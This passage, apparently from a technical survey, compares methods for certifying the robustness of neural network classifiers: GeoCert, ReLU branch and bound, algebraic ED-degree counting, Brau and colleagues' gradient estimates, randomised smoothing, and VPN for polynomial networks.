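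The exact distances also show how much larger than necessary a strong attack's perturbations can be. In the images that Jordan and colleagues display, GeoCert's perturbations were on average 31.6% smaller than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is a local search.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) describes branch and bound as the most effective complete verifier. For ReLU networks, branch and bound usually splits on the hidden units instead of the inputs, because fixing a unit as on or off makes it linear. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that this has worked better than splitting the input box. Only units that can switch within the permitted region need a split. If none can, the network is affine there and no split is needed. Small perturbations are easier to verify because they let fewer units switch. Polynomial networks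 have no such units, so VPN must split the inputs.

### Does the algebraic count extend to ReLU networks?

The reduction to one equation per rival class holds for any continuous classifier, including ReLU networks. Alexandr and colleagues show in an appendix that within each linear region of a ReLU network, the boundary is part of a hyperplane, which has ED degree 1 and an empty ED discriminant. The difficulty comes from the number of regions and how their pieces of boundary fit together.

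For ReLU networks, counting critical points therefore adds little beyond counting pieces, and it misses some candidates for the nearest boundary point. In the last quadrant of the example above, the perpendicular from the input meets the line $x_1+4x_2=1$ outside the quadrant, so the nearest point of that piece is its endpoint $(0,\,0.25)$. A verifier has to include such edges and corners, as GeoCert does when it computes the distance to a face.

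Alexandr and colleagues explain that as the input moves, the nearest boundary point can switch from one flat piece to another or move onto an edge where pieces meet. They suggest studying networks whose activations are polynomial splines, which are functions made of several polynomial pieces. Each region of such a network would have its own curved boundary and critical points, and a verifier would also have to search the regions.

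### Fast estimates with a limited guarantee

The gradient method of Brau and colleagues avoids both kinds of search. For each rival it needs one gradient and the network's values along one line, so its running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to evaluate. However, dividing the line's length by $\rho$ gives a valid certificate only within some distance $\sigma$ of the boundary.

Brau and colleagues derive a lower bound on $\sigma$. For $\rho\approx1.46$, the value they single out, it is

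$$\sigma\;\ge\;0.135\cdot\frac{\text{smallest length of }\nabla B\text{ near the boundary}}{\text{largest norm of the second-derivative matrix there}} .$$

In the two-input network, the gradient on the boundary has length at least 5.69 and the second-derivative matrix has norm 16.18, so the formula's guarantee extends at most $\sigma=0.047$ from the boundary. It doesn't cover the inputs $(0,1)$ and $(-2,0)$, which are 0.105 and 1.2265 away.

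The true $\sigma$ may be much larger than this bound, but finding it requires global information about the network. Brau and colleagues note that choosing the best $\rho$ would require knowing all the classifier's stationary points. They instead estimate $\sigma$ from experiments, so a certificate that uses their estimate is not a proof.

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for Euclidean perturbations, but for a new classifier, not the original network. The new classifier runs the original network on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and combines the results.

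### Which polynomial networks suit which method

The algebraic benchmark goes up to eight inputs, while VPN has certified images with 27,648. But the number of inputs does not limit the algebraic method on VPN's quadratic networks. With 16 hidden units, each a product of two linear factors, the boundary polynomial depends on at most 32 linear expressions in the pixels. Each rival class therefore has at most 64 isolated critical points, whether the image has 784 inputs or 27,648.

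Finding these points doesn't require homotopy continuation in many variables. When $B$ is quadratic, one can choose perpendicular axes along which its quadratic part has no mixed terms, as Alexandr and colleagues do in one of their proofs. Each coordinate of a critical point is then a ratio of two linear expressions in $\lambda$. Substituting these ratios into $B=0$ leaves a single polynomial equation in $\lambda$, here of degree at most 64. It should therefore be feasible to compute exact Euclidean radii for VPN's quadratic networks. These radii would not replace VPN's results for boxes, because the largest box inside a ball of radius $r$ in 27,648 dimensions has a half-width of only about $r/166$.

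At degree 4 the advantage shifts to VPN. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compare bounds on networks with 25 hidden units, whose boundaries at degree 4 depend on up to 100 linear expressions. The general bound on the ED degree is then about $10^{48}$. The true ED degree may be much lower because of the product structure, but the formulas of Alexandr and colleagues don't cover this architecture. VPN doesn't use the ED degree, and at small $\epsilon$ it settles nearly every image for the degree-4 networks in its tests.
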